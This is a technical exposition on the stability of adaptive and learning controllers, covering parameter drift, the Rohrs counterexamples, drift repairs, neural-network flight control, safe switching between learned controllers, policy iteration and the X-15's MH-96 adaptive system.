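It remains to show that x tends to zero. Since k is bounded and rises at the rate gx², the total area under x² is finite. The state x also changes at a bounded rate, so each return to any given distance from zero would add at least a fixed amount of area. It can therefore return to that distance only finitely often.

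The equations also give the exact path, because x² + (k − a)²/g stays constant. The final gain is

a + √((k₀ − a)² + gx₀²)

where x₀ and k₀ are the starting values. With a = g = 1 and k₀ = 0, the gain ends at 2.4 if the state starts at 1 and at 4.2 if it starts at 3. Neither is a "true" value, since any gain above 1 stabilises the plant.

This result is weaker than asymptotic stability of the starting condition. With k₀ = 0, a deviation of only 0.01 grows to about 1 before the gain is large enough to reduce it. Raising g to 100 cuts that peak to about 0.1. The proof also assumes that the input affects the plant in the expected direction. If the sign of that effect were reversed, every increase in k would make the plant more unstable.

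### Persistent excitation

Learning the plant's actual parameters takes more than good control. Let φ be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters. It is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI

over every time interval of length T, where I is the identity matrix. In words, φ must keep moving in every direction, with at least a minimum strength. The signal (sin t, cos t) meets the condition, with T = 2π and α = π. The signal (sin t, sin t) does not, because it always lies along one line and reveals only the sum of the two parameters.

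Persistent excitation is the continuing version of the rank condition for recorded data, and data from a fixed linear controller satisfy neither condition. In the adaptive loop above, x decays, so the excitation vanishes as control succeeds. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that tracking does not require persistent excitation, so a controller can be safe to use before it has learned the plant. Without excitation, however, a disturbance can make the parameters drift.

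### Drift under a constant disturbance

Add a constant push d to the plant:

dx/dt = (a − k)x + d

Once k is well above a, the state settles close to d/(k − a). It cannot reach zero, so k never stops rising. Substituting this value of x into the adaptation law gives

dk/dt ≈ gd²/(k − a)²,  so  k ≈ a + (3gd²t)^(1/3)

The gain grows without limit, roughly as the cube root of 3gd²t. The error shrinks as the gain rises, so an operator watching the state would see only improvement.

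Now suppose that the actuator responds through two lags of 0.1 s each, which the designer left out of the model. For a fixed gain and a = 1, the closed loop has the characteristic polynomial

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1)

It is stable only for k between 1 and 16.2. With g = d = 1, the drift estimate gives:

| Time | Gain k | State x |
|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 7.7 | 0.15 |
| 500 s | 12.4 | 0.087 |
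| 1,000 s | 15.4 | 0.069 |
| 1,170 s | 16.2 | 0.066 |

At about 1,170 s, just when its error is smallest, the loop becomes unstable. An oscillation with a period of 0.7 s starts to grow, increasing roughly tenfold in the first 100 s. The oscillation then raises x², which makes the gain k rise faster. This law cannot lower k, so the loop cannot recover.

The time to instability is proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the push. Reducing the push from 1 to 0.1 delays instability to more than 32 hours, longer than many tests would run.

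### The counterexamples of Rohrs and colleagues

By 1980, several groups had proved that adaptive controllers were globally stable. Their proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which determines how far its output lags behind its input at high frequencies. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues objected in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982) that no physical plant satisfies this assumption, because every plant has fast dynamics that the model leaves out.

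They designed an adaptive controller for the first-order plant 2/(s + 1), with 3/(s + 3) as the reference model. The simulated plant also contained a fast, well-damped component, 229/(s² + 30s + 229). The controller adapted two gains, one on the measured output and one on the command. Some of the first disturbance simulations contained errors, which other researchers pointed out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, published corrected runs:

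| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output settles, gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Output settles, gain drifts, then unstable |

In the 1982 version, a constant disturbance of 0.000003 seemed enough to destabilise the loop in the last case, but the corrected run used a disturbance of 3, a million times larger.

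That last run has the same mechanism as the example above. When the command is zero, the feedback gain grows at a rate equal to the square of the measured output. With fixed gains, this plant becomes unstable when the feedback gain exceeds about 17, and the slow-drift estimate is that the gain reaches this value at about 800 s.

The runs at 16.1 rad/s fail differently. At that frequency, the plant's response lags by 180°, so a correction arrives with the wrong sign and reinforces the oscillation. The adaptation law multiplies the error by a measured signal and integrates the product. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product usually has a non-zero average, and its integral grows for as long as the wave lasts. Rohrs and colleagues describe this as an operator with infinite gain. In his doctoral thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (1982), Rohrs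 reports such an operator in every adaptive algorithm he examined.

The 1983 paper concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". It also stated that a smaller disturbance only delays the instability, and that low-pass filters on the output or the error do not eliminate it.

### The replies

Åström (1983), in *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control*, was among the first to respond. Both Åström and Krause's group introduced an averaging analysis, which Riedle and Kokotovic developed into a sharp test in a 1984 conference paper. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) gives a self-contained proof of this test. If adaptation is slow, a parameter responds to the average of many small corrections, so it is enough to check whether that average moves the parameter in the right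 direction.

Let H(jω) be the frequency response from parameter error to tracking error. On average, signals at frequency ω correct the parameter if the real part of H(jω) is positive and increase its error if the real part is negative. Slow adaptation is stable if the signals' energy, weighted by the size of the real part, lies mostly at frequencies where the real part is positive. If frequencies with a negative real part dominate strongly enough, the parameters drift, even when the signals are persistently exciting and adaptation is extremely slow.

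For the loop that Rohrs and colleagues simulated, the real part at the starting gains changes sign at about 4.1 rad/s. Both of their test frequencies are above this value, where the test indicates instability. But the test is local and cannot predict a whole run in which the gains move far from their starting values. For example, the command at 8 rad/s caused no instability in the simulation.

The replies therefore narrowed the claim. Commands with most of their energy at low frequencies can be safe, and filters chosen with H in mind can improve the balance. But this analysis assumes no disturbance, so it does not rule out the drift caused by a constant push. For systems with disturbances, Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the signals of a controller following a reference model stay bounded if persistent excitation is large enough compared with the largest disturbance. Meeting this condition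 may require commands that shake the machine more than its operator would like.

Too little excitation can also cause bursting. The parameters drift while the loop appears quiet, until the loop becomes unstable and the output oscillates. The oscillation supplies the missing excitation, the parameters recover, and the loop is quiet until the next burst. An operator might see long stretches of excellent tracking between bursts.

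By 1985 the two sides had written a joint report, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985).

### Repairs that stop the drift

Most repairs change the adaptation law so that a small, persistent error cannot raise the gain forever. The table shows four of them applied to the running law, with a = g = d = 1.

| Change to the law | Gain settles at | State settles at |
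|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Shrinks until the loop becomes unstable |
| Dead zone: no adaptation while \|x\| ≤ 0.1 | 11 | 0.10 |
| Leakage: dk/dt = x² − 0.01k | 5.3 | 0.23 |
| Error-scaled leakage: dk/dt = x² − 0.01\|x\|k | 10.5 | 0.105 |
| Limit: k may not exceed 10 | 10 | 0.11 |

All four keep the gain below 16.2, but all leave an error that the original law would have continued to reduce.

A dead zone works only if it is wide enough for the disturbance. With a width of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the gain would move toward 21 and cross the stability limit on the way. The designer therefore needs a bound on the disturbance and has to accept errors within the dead zone even when the disturbance stops.

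Leakage, also called σ-modification, constantly pulls the gain back towards zero. If the leakage rate is gσ, the Lyapunov calculation becomes

dV/dt = −(k* − a)x² + xd − σk(k − k*)

This is negative whenever x or k is large, so both stay bounded for any bounded disturbance, and the designer does not need to know the bound. However, leakage also reduces the gain when it is still needed. With no disturbance, σ = 0.01, and a start at x = 1 and k = 0, the controller brings the state to practically zero, and the gain then decays until the plant is unstable again. After more than three minutes near zero, the state climbs back to about 0.7. Later bursts are smaller, and the state eventually settles at 0.1 or −0.1. Leakage therefore stops the drift, but the state no longer converges to zero as the original law guaranteed.

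Error-scaled leakage, or e-modification, reduces this problem by making the leak shrink as the error shrinks. In the same test without a disturbance, the state converges to zero and the gain stays near 2.4.

The most direct repair is to limit the parameters, usually called projection, but the allowed range must contain a stabilising gain and no dangerous ones. If a were 12, no gain up to 10 would stabilise the plant. The upper limit also depends on the unmodelled lags. If each lag were 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s, the loop would become unstable at k = 6.4, and of the four repairs only plain leakage would settle at a gain below that. Proofs that the system stays bounded under disturbances alone do not cover unmodelled lags. Annaswamy and Fradkov say that robustness to unmodelled dynamics is considerably harder to achieve, and report that many of the later proofs rely on projection.

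Normalisation limits the speed of adaptation rather than its end point. Dividing the right-hand side of dk/dt = gx² by 1 + x² keeps the rate below g, however large the state becomes. If x starts at 10 and k at 0, with g = 1, the gain ends at 3.4 instead of 11, which leaves more room below the stability limit. But the state first climbs to 16.5, compared with 10.05 under the original law. Normalisation hardly slows the drift under a small disturbance, because x² is then much less than 1. Designers therefore combine it with one of the other repairs.

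L1 adaptive control separates fast estimation from slower control. Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan introduced it in the 2000s, and it has since flown on research aircraft. The controller updates its estimates quickly, keeps them within set limits, and passes the resulting control signal through a low-pass filter so that rapid changes in the estimates do not reach the actuator. The filter must satisfy a small-gain condition based on the assumed range of the unknown parameters. The controller can cancel only the part of the uncertainty that changes slowly enough to pass through the filter. An unstable plant also requires a minimum filter speed. With a = 1, a first-order filter slower than 1 rad/s cannot stabilise the example, even with perfect estimates.

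Input limits need a separate correction. When the actuator is at its limit, a higher gain cannot reduce the error, but the adaptation law keeps raising the gain because the error persists. One remedy calculates the difference between the commanded input and the input the actuator delivers, then removes the predicted effect of that difference from the error used for adaptation. This keeps the parameters bounded, but it cannot enlarge the set of states from which the actuator can recover an unstable plant.

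### Neural networks that adapt online

Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, use the same approach for networks that learn during flight. A conventional controller handles the known part of the aircraft's dynamics, and a network estimates the rest as Ŵᵀμ(x). Here μ(x) is the output of the hidden layer and Ŵ contains the output weights. The weights follow

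dŴ/dt = Γμ(x)eᵀ

where Γ sets the learning rate and e is the tracking error. This is again a signal multiplied by an error and integrated, so it can drift in the same way.

Even the best weights leave some approximation error ε. In the Lyapunov calculation, ε acts like a disturbance:

dV/dt = −eᵀ(k₁e − ε)

V falls when the tracking error is larger than about ε/k₁. Emami and colleagues conclude that the tracking error stays bounded, though they note that the weights may drift indefinitely. The inequality alone does not fully support the claim about the tracking error, because V also includes the weight errors and can rise while the tracking error is small. The bound that V places on later tracking errors can therefore grow with time. A complete proof must use one of the repairs to bound the weights and must also guarantee that the state stays where the bound on ε holds.

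Emami and colleagues tested the repairs on NASA's Generic Transport Model, a detailed aircraft simulation. With 20 neurons in the network, the weights appeared to converge without any repair, and adding one made tracking worse, raising the average pitch-rate error by about 66% with a dead zone, 60% with leakage and 19% with error-scaled leakage. With 70 neurons, the weights drifted without a repair. They report that all three repairs then prevented the drift and improved tracking, with error-scaled leakage performing best.

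A likely reason is that a larger network has more combinations of weights that produce nearly the same output along the flown path. The flight data is not enough to tell these combinations apart, so persistent excitation is harder to achieve. Making the network larger can therefore reduce ε but make its weights less stable.

Most of these designs adapt only the output layer. The network's output is then linear in the adapted weights, which makes the cancellation in the Lyapunov calculation possible. Annaswamy and Fradkov found very few solutions for networks whose hidden layers also adapt. In a satellite simulation by Emami and colleagues, adapting the hidden layer as well reduced the average attitude errors by about 40%. According to their tables, the error in the network's estimate of the unknown dynamics rose from 0.0026 to 0.0039, although they describe a fall in the text. If the tables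 are right, the network controlled the satellite better even though it estimated the dynamics less accurately, which the theory permits when excitation is insufficient.

The Lyapunov calculation above works for any learning rate in continuous time, but digital hardware runs in discrete time, where the learning rate multiplied by the squared size of μ must stay below 1. Adding neurons tends to increase μ, so a rate that is safe for a small network may be too high for a larger one. In the aircraft simulations, combining many neurons with a high learning rate produced large errors, which shorter time steps reduced.

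Concurrent learning addresses the shortage of excitation by storing informative data from earlier in the flight and learning from them alongside new measurements. If the network can represent the unknown dynamics exactly, a sufficiently varied stretch of data is enough for both the tracking error and the weight errors to converge exponentially. The method needs accurate estimates of how fast the state was changing, which may be hard to get from noisy sensors. Data recorded before damage or a change of load can also keep the weights near values that are no longer right.

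## What happens when a learned controller is replaced by an updated one?

Switching repeatedly between two controllers can make the loop unstable even if each controller keeps it stable on its own. The adaptive laws in the previous section change the parameters continuously, and their proofs cover the parameters along with the state. Other learning software trains for a while, installs the result and trains again, so the parameters change in jumps. Verifying each new controller separately doesn't rule out instability, because a proof for one set of weights applies only while those weights stay in place.

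### Stable controllers in an unstable sequence

Two closed-loop matrices, which appeared earlier as an example of loops with no common Lyapunov function, show the problem:

A = [ 0, 2 ; 0, 0 ],  B = [ 0, 0 ; 2, 0 ]

All their eigenvalues are zero, so both controllers pass the usual stability test with ease, yet alternating them quadruples the state every two steps.

Each controller doubles one component of the state before removing it. Here the switch always comes between these two steps, so the other controller doubles the result again.

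Holding each controller for two steps solves the problem, because A² and B² are both zero. The effect of a gust can then grow to at most four times the gust's size before it disappears, and if no gust exceeds W, the state stays within W + 2W + 4W = 7W.

With one state variable, switching is much less dangerous. In the running example, all stabilising gains share the Lyapunov function V = x², so a learner can change k at every step, provided the closed-loop factors stay a fixed distance from ±1. With the factors 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the loop is stable at each setting, but the product of the factors tends to 1/2, so the state does not converge to zero.

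### Minimum holding times

Suppose that every controller in a set satisfies |xₜ| ≤ Cρᵗ|x₀| with the same C and ρ. If each one stays in place for at least τ steps and Cρ^τ is below 1, the state shrinks between one switch and the next. The minimum holding time is therefore any whole number of steps above

ln C / ln(1/ρ)

The wait is 22 steps for an overshoot of C = 10 and a decay factor of ρ = 0.9. A larger overshoot or slower decay lengthens the wait, during which the learner cannot respond to a change in the plant.

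If all the controllers share a Lyapunov function V that falls by at least a fixed fraction per step, no wait is needed between updates. The designer has to choose between requiring every controller to share one V and limiting how quickly one controller may replace another.

### Slow changes

Small changes can be safe even without a holding time. Suppose the axes of the matrix A turn by an angle φ at every step. Each resulting matrix would bring any state to zero in two steps if it stayed in place. Applied in sequence, the matrices multiply the size of the state by 2 sin φ at each step after the first. The state shrinks by about two thirds per step at 10°, keeps its size at 30°, and grows by 3% per step at 31°. At 90° the sequence alternates between A and B, apart from a sign, and the state doubles at every step.

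Lyapunov's method explains why slow change is safe. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function V, which falls by some fraction at each step. A small parameter change replaces V with a slightly different function, whose value at the current state may be slightly higher. If this increase is smaller than the fall, and zero is the equilibrium for every parameter value, the state still converges to zero.

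If the equilibrium moves with the parameter, the state cannot converge to a fixed point. Pomet and Praly (1988), in *A result on robust boundedness*, study this case with the equation

dx/dt = f(p(t), x) + e(t)

where p is the changing parameter and e a disturbance. They assume that for every fixed p, without a disturbance, each trajectory enters a bounded set Kₚ and stays there. Their Lyapunov function is T(p, x), the time that the state would need to reach Kₚ if p stopped changing. For fixed p, T falls by one second per second. Changes in p and disturbances can slow this countdown, but they cannot stop it if they are small enough.

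For example, let dx/dt = −(x − p), and let Kₚ contain the points within 0.1 of p. If p moves at a constant 0.05 per second, T falls by at least half a second per second while the state is outside Kₚ. A state that starts 1 unit away has T = 2.3 s, so it enters the moving set within 4.6 s and never leaves. Its distance from p approaches 0.05 rather than 0. If p moved faster than 0.1 per second, the state would fall behind the set.

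Pomet and Praly prove this kind of result for change that is small but never stops. They also prove that if the parameter's total movement over all time is finite and the disturbance fades sufficiently, the state's distance from the moving set tends to zero. The state may still leave the set repeatedly, but its excursions become briefer.

Both theorems require the effect of p on the motion to stay bounded far from Kₚ. This excludes the linear equation dx/dt = A(p)x, where the effect grows with x, although older results cover slowly varying linear systems. Another condition limits how much a small disturbance can alter a trajectory that starts far away. To show why they need this condition, Pomet and Praly give an example of a plant whose undisturbed trajectories all converge. A disturbance of size 1/(1 + t) drives some of them to infinity, even though it decays to zero.

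In a learning system, how fast the parameters p change depends on the data, and therefore on the trajectory whose stability is in question. Pomet and Praly could bound this speed in advance only for an idealised estimator, which requires the state's exact rate of change.

The plant's parameters can also vary in a known way. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function that both depend on such a parameter, for example the mass of a rocket as it burns propellant.

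### Gains that a network sets at every step

In *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) train a network that reads a short history of a robot arm's motion and continually resets its controller's gains. They prove that the tracking error decays exponentially if the chosen gains always make one fixed function V fall at a rate of at least αV. If the network outputs gains that violate this condition, a projection can replace them with the nearest gains that satisfy it.

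The theorem assumes that suitable gains exist in every state, that the network is Lipschitz continuous and that its inputs change at a limited speed. The proof uses only the first assumption. The result therefore relies on a common Lyapunov function, and the stability argument does not limit how fast the gains may change.

Enforcing the condition is harder because V's rate of change depends on friction, which in this problem has an internal state that the sensors cannot measure. A projection based only on the measured state could therefore allow gains under which V rises.

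In simulations of a two-joint arm carrying up to 1.5 kg, learned gains reduced the tracking error compared with fixed gains by an average of 51% when the friction's memory lasted one second, 55% when it lasted two, and 32% when it lasted five. Cirrincione and Fagiolini count four failures among the ten training runs in the five-second setting but list only three: two that diverged and one that learned to ignore the payload. The theorem covers the arm's motion under suitable gains but does not cover the training that is supposed to find them.

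### A monitor that can reject updates

In *Stable adaptive control with online learning* (2004), Ng and Kim proposed a monitor that works with any learning algorithm. They consider a linear plant with known matrices, so every proposed gain gives a known closed-loop matrix. Even if a learner uses only two gains, whether the state stays bounded can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. The monitor therefore accepts only changes that pass a sufficient test for boundedness.

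The test uses the largest singular value of a matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Requiring this value to be below 1 for every D would guarantee stability, but it would also reject many good controllers that overshoot before they settle. Ng and Kim therefore apply the limit to products of N matrices. Before accepting a new matrix D, the monitor computes the largest singular value of

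D × (the last N − 1 matrices in use)

D² × (the last N − 2 matrices in use)

and so on up to Dᴺ. All N values must be at most 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. These products describe what happens over the next N steps if the new gain stays in place. If any value is too large, the old gain remains.

Suppose, for example, that matrix A has been in use and the learner always proposes whichever of A and B is not in use. With N = 3, the monitor accepts B because BAA, BBA and BBB are all zero. At the next step it rejects A because ABA stretches some vectors eightfold. One step later it accepts A because ABB is zero. The monitor therefore enforces the two-step holding time even though no one has calculated it.

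Ng and Kim prove that the state then stays bounded whatever the learner proposes, if the disturbances are bounded, the gains are limited in size, and the initial controller is stable and passes the test. They also state a partial converse: if the learner chooses from a finite set of stabilising gains and switches rarely enough, a monitor with a large enough N accepts every proposal.

The first experiment alternates between two closed-loop matrices, [ 0.9, 0 ; 10, 0.9 ] and [ 0.9, 10 ; 0, 0.9 ]. Each loop is stable on its own but can amplify a deviation about 39-fold before the deviation decays. Switching at every step multiplies the state by about 100 every two steps. With N = 150 and ε = 0.1, the monitor allowed a switch only about every 140 steps, and the state stayed small.

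Regular switching between these two loops is stable when each stays in place for 63 steps, so the monitor waited more than twice as long as necessary. If N were 100, the initial controller would pass the test, but the monitor would never accept a switch.

The theorem guarantees that the response stays bounded, but the bound is too large to be useful. It limits the state to N(1 + s)ᴺ/ε times the largest disturbance, where s is an upper limit on the size of the closed-loop matrices. For this experiment, that is more than 10¹⁵⁰ times the largest disturbance. An operator who needs the response to stay within a tolerance would have to check that separately.

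The second experiment simulates a Boeing 747 whose controller receives measurements of only the bank angle and roll rate. The noise in the two sensors varies, so a learner estimates it online and recomputes the Kalman filter and the control gains. Occasionally a learning step overshoots and produces a negative noise variance. The design software then sets the filter gain to zero, so the filter stops using the measurements. The aircraft went into growing oscillations without the monitor, but the same disturbances caused only small deviations when the monitor was there to reject the faulty gains. The monitor needed correct equations for the aircraft and filter, but no information about the bug.

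When the plant is uncertain, the monitor can test every combination of possible plant matrices, but k candidates give kᴺ combinations. Ng and Kim suggest rescaling the state so that a small N is enough, sometimes N = 1. When N = 1, the test amounts to finding a common quadratic Lyapunov function. They also report that the monitor stabilised an adaptive controller in simulations of a helicopter, using a linear approximation of its dynamics.

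*UQ-ACE* (2026) applies similar screening to control loops that engineers cannot safely disturb for experiments. It looks for a controller that meets the performance targets while staying as close as possible to the current one. Each candidate must pass a stability check that accounts for the uncertainty in the recorded data.

### Updates within a certified region

A rejected update leaves the machine with its old controller and no better knowledge of the plant. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, combine updates with experiments that make larger updates possible. They start with an approximate model, a Lyapunov function V and a controller that stabilises the plant near its equilibrium. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error range to each prediction, estimates the difference between the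 approximate model and the plant. One round works as follows:

1. The software lays a grid over the states and calculates the highest value that V could take after one step from each grid point, given the error range.
2. This value must be below the current V by a margin that covers the states between grid points. The largest contour of V within which every grid point passes bounds the certified region.
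3. The learner looks for the state and input in this region about which the model is most uncertain, considering only inputs that are sure to keep the next state inside. It drives the plant there and records the result.
4. The new measurement narrows the error range, and the learner updates the policy and recalculates the region.

In the running example, where the input is limited to 0.3, data can enlarge the certified region. Suppose b is known only to lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The largest input may then move the state by as little as 0.24, so the learner can certify only states with |x| below 1.2. From x = 1.1 it may apply the input −0.2, which leads to 1.16 at most, but not zero, which would lead to 1.32, outside the region. One step with an input of 0.3, measured to within 0.015, determines b to within 0.05. If the new range is 0.95 to 1.05, the certified region grows to |x| < 1.425.

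Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ across all updates together, every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction of its policy and no experiment takes the state out of that region. This guarantee depends on error ranges that contain the true dynamics everywhere, which requires the unknown part of the plant to be smooth in a specified sense. If an update shrinks the region, the learner can return to the previous policy.

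Their theory keeps V fixed, so V is a common Lyapunov function for all the policies on the states that their certified regions share. A new policy can take over at any time if the current state lies in its certified region. But in the experiments, V is an estimate of the total future cost. If V changes along with the policy, stability under frequent updates needs a separate argument.

The experiment used a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. The approximate model assumed too low a mass and no friction, and the policy was a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements the certified region had grown and control had improved, and the pendulum never fell. But the error ranges used a fixed factor of 2, because the theoretical factor would have made learning much slower. The stated confidence therefore applies to each state separately, and the chance of an error somewhere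 in the region can be considerably higher. The grid is also impractical for more than a few state variables.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, replace the grid over all states with a plan computed at each step. Every plan must end in a set known to be safe, which guarantees a safe input at the next step too. With high probability, the system satisfies its safety constraints throughout learning. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole.

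### Policy iteration

If every controller produced during training is stable, the machine can run any of them, and training can stop at any point. Policy iteration produces only stable controllers when it starts from a stabilising one and does not discount future costs. It first calculates V(x), the total cost of running the current controller from each state x. It then builds a new controller that chooses the input minimising the immediate cost plus V at the next state, and repeats both steps.

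The new controller satisfies

V(next x) ≤ V(x) − (cost of the current step)

so the old controller's total cost is a Lyapunov function for the new controller. *Boundary Collisions and Weak Excitation in LQR Policy-Gradient Flows* (2026) credits the classical algorithms for linear plants to Kleinman and Hewer. *Policy iteration* (2022) proves the property for nonlinear plants, with a single bound on overshoot and convergence that holds for every iteration.

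These controllers can also replace each other without a holding time, as long as they run in the order the algorithm produced them. At every state, the new controller's total cost is no higher than the old one's. V therefore cannot rise at a switch, and it falls between switches. This argument assumes exact calculations and no disturbances.

When the cost is discounted, starting from a stabilizing controller does not guarantee that the updated controllers will also be stabilizing. The table shows policy iteration in the running example with b = 1, a cost of x² + 10u² and a discount factor of γ = 0.5.

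| Controller | Gain k | State multiplied by | Discounted cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.20 | 11.22 |
| After one update | 0.43 | 0.77 | 4.06 |
| After two updates | 0.20 | 0.998 | 2.81 |
| After three updates | 0.15 | 1.05 | 2.73 |

Every update lowers the cost, but the third makes the loop unstable. As shown earlier, the optimal controller for this discount is itself unstable.

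de Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues (2024), in *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs*, give conditions under which the controllers eventually become stable and stay so. The discount factor must lie above a threshold that ensures the optimal controller is stable. The initial controller needs only a finite discounted cost, so it may be unstable. In one example with three state variables, the first controller makes one of them grow by a fifteenth at each step. For γ = 0.86, de Brusse and colleagues guarantee exponential stability after 20 iterations. Earlier controllers may or may not be stable, so the first 20 updates should take place in simulation.

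Their threshold is cautious. In the running example it is about 0.85, although the optimal loop is stable for any γ above about 0.59.

A discount factor can also help a learner that starts without a stabilising controller. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) begins with a factor low enough to give the initial policy a finite cost, then raises it during training. When the factor reaches 1, the policy stabilises the actual plant with high probability. Until then, it is only sure to stabilise an artificially damped version of the plant.

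### Policy gradients and the learning rate

Policy-gradient methods change the controller's parameters in the direction that lowers the cost. For linear plants with an undiscounted cost, the cost tends to infinity as the controller approaches the edge of the stable range. As *Data-Driven Continuous-Time LQR* (2026) describes, an idealised method that changes the gain continuously therefore stays in the stable range if it starts there, and it converges to the optimum.

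Real training takes finite steps, which can move the gain out of the stable range. In the running example with γ = 1, a starting gain of 0.25 is just inside the stable range of 0.2 to 2.2, and the slope of the cost there is about −273. A learning rate of 0.001 moves the gain to 0.52, close to the optimum of 0.49. A rate of 0.01 moves it in the same, correct direction but as far as 2.98, and the state then changes sign and grows by almost 80% at each step. Because the cost is steep near the edge of the stable range, a given learning rate is most dangerous where the stability margin is smallest.

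*Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe, 2026) derives a safe learning rate for a small neural controller. The controlled system is linear with one state variable, and the network adds a correction to a gain already known to stabilise it. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without bias terms, so it applies one gain to positive states and another to negative states.

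They show that a training step changes the closed-loop factor on each side to

(1 − t) × (old factor) + t × (target factor) + (small error)

The target is at least as stable as the optimal controller. If t lies between 0 and 1, the new factor is a weighted average of two stable factors, plus an error. The error comes from neurons that switch sides because their input weights change sign. Limiting the learning rate keeps t below 1, and a suitable random initialisation keeps the error small.

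If the network is wide enough, every controller during training is stable, and the excess cost shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per step. The probability that this result holds approaches 1 exponentially as the network gets wider. The result requires exact gradients, a plant without noise, starting states on both sides of zero and a discounted optimum that is itself stable.

In the experiments, training remained stable even from a starting factor of 0.995. These runs do not test the theorem, however, because their learning rate of 0.0005 was higher than the theorem allows. One of its four limits on the rate, the reciprocal of the largest possible gradient, is at most 0.00002 for this plant, and the others may be stricter. The neural controllers also improved faster than controllers that trained the gains directly at the same nominal rate. This may be largely because the network's weights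 made its effective steps about five times as large at the start.

Switching is also not a problem with a single state variable, because all the controllers in the theorem share the Lyapunov function x². The machine could therefore install every update immediately. With more state variables, a safe learning rate could keep each controller stable, but the sequence of controllers would still need a common Lyapunov function, sufficiently small changes or a minimum holding time.

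## What have flight experience and certification rules shown about learning controllers?

Adaptive controllers have handled large changes in aircraft dynamics well, but one contributed to a fatal crash after 64 flights. Later flight tests used some of the fixes described earlier, such as dead zones and leakage. Aviation rules require the aircraft to be stable regardless of what controls it, but Europe's newer definitions of stability for machine learning apply to the model instead of the closed loop.

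### A controller that kept its gain at the stability limit

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from dense air, where a small movement of a control surface has a large effect, to altitudes where the surfaces have almost no effect and only small thrusters can turn the aircraft. One of the three X-15s, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which continually adjusted one gain each for pitch, roll and yaw.

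In pitch and roll, the MH-96 converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation and multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by the gain. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe how it set the gain:

1. A filter picked out oscillations near the natural frequency of the loop that drove the control surfaces.
2. A circuit measured the size of these oscillations and compared it with a fixed reference.
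3. Motors raised the gain if the oscillations were smaller than the reference and lowered it if they were larger.

The gain therefore rose to the critical gain, the value at which the loop is about to become unstable. In the running example, the same rule would raise k until bk reached 2.2, where the state changes sign at every step without shrinking. If b then halved, k would double and the response would stay the same, without any measurement of b. But a loop held at this point has no gain margin. The MH-96's designers accepted a margin of nearly zero in the loop that drove the surfaces. They kept the critical oscillation faster than the aircraft's own motion, so that motion could remain well damped.

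The method lowered the gain whenever it detected oscillation in the filter's frequency range, on the assumption that excessive gain was the cause. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements also contain these frequencies, so they pushed the gain below the critical value. The opposite error, too high a gain, was more dangerous. A large, slow command could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation that should have lowered the gain. The gain then rose past the critical value, and the oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed and it became a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a constant size.

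The MH-96 had an upper limit on its gain, one of the repairs for parameter drift discussed earlier. However, the limit had to allow the high gains needed in thin air, which cause instability in dense air, so no fixed limit could have suited both.

### A good record before the accident

The MH-96 first flew on the X-15 in December 1961. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), only two lasting failures affected its performance in 65 flights, and the pilot noticed one of them. Maintenance technicians found eight other component failures that had not affected performance in flight.

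Pilots preferred the X-15-3, which had an adaptive controller, for flights out of the atmosphere. During re-entry, the controller's high gain removed most oscillations before the air thickened, whereas the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s often left some. In other phases, pilots rated the two kinds of controller similarly. A damping ratio of 0 means that an oscillation never fades, and a ratio of 1 means that the aircraft returns without oscillating. The adaptive controller kept the ratio near 0.5. The fixed-gain controller let it vary but kept it above 0.3 in reasonably dense air, and pilots could not tell the difference.

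Some of the X-15-3's advantage did not come from adaptation. In NASA's report, a pilot also credits automatic attitude hold and a single stick for both thrusters and control surfaces. Thompson and Welsh point out that a fixed-gain controller could include such automatic modes too.

Simulator tests gave stronger evidence that the controller could tolerate parameter changes. Engineers changed the aircraft's basic stability enough to make it unflyable without assistance, and pilots still rated the aircraft acceptable with the MH-96. These results apply to operation near the critical gain, but NASA reports that in flight the gain was usually some distance from that value.

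NASA also describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The horizontal stabilisers controlled both pitch and roll, and a pitch command had used all their available speed. In one incident, the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value, and the pilot's initial command had been modest.

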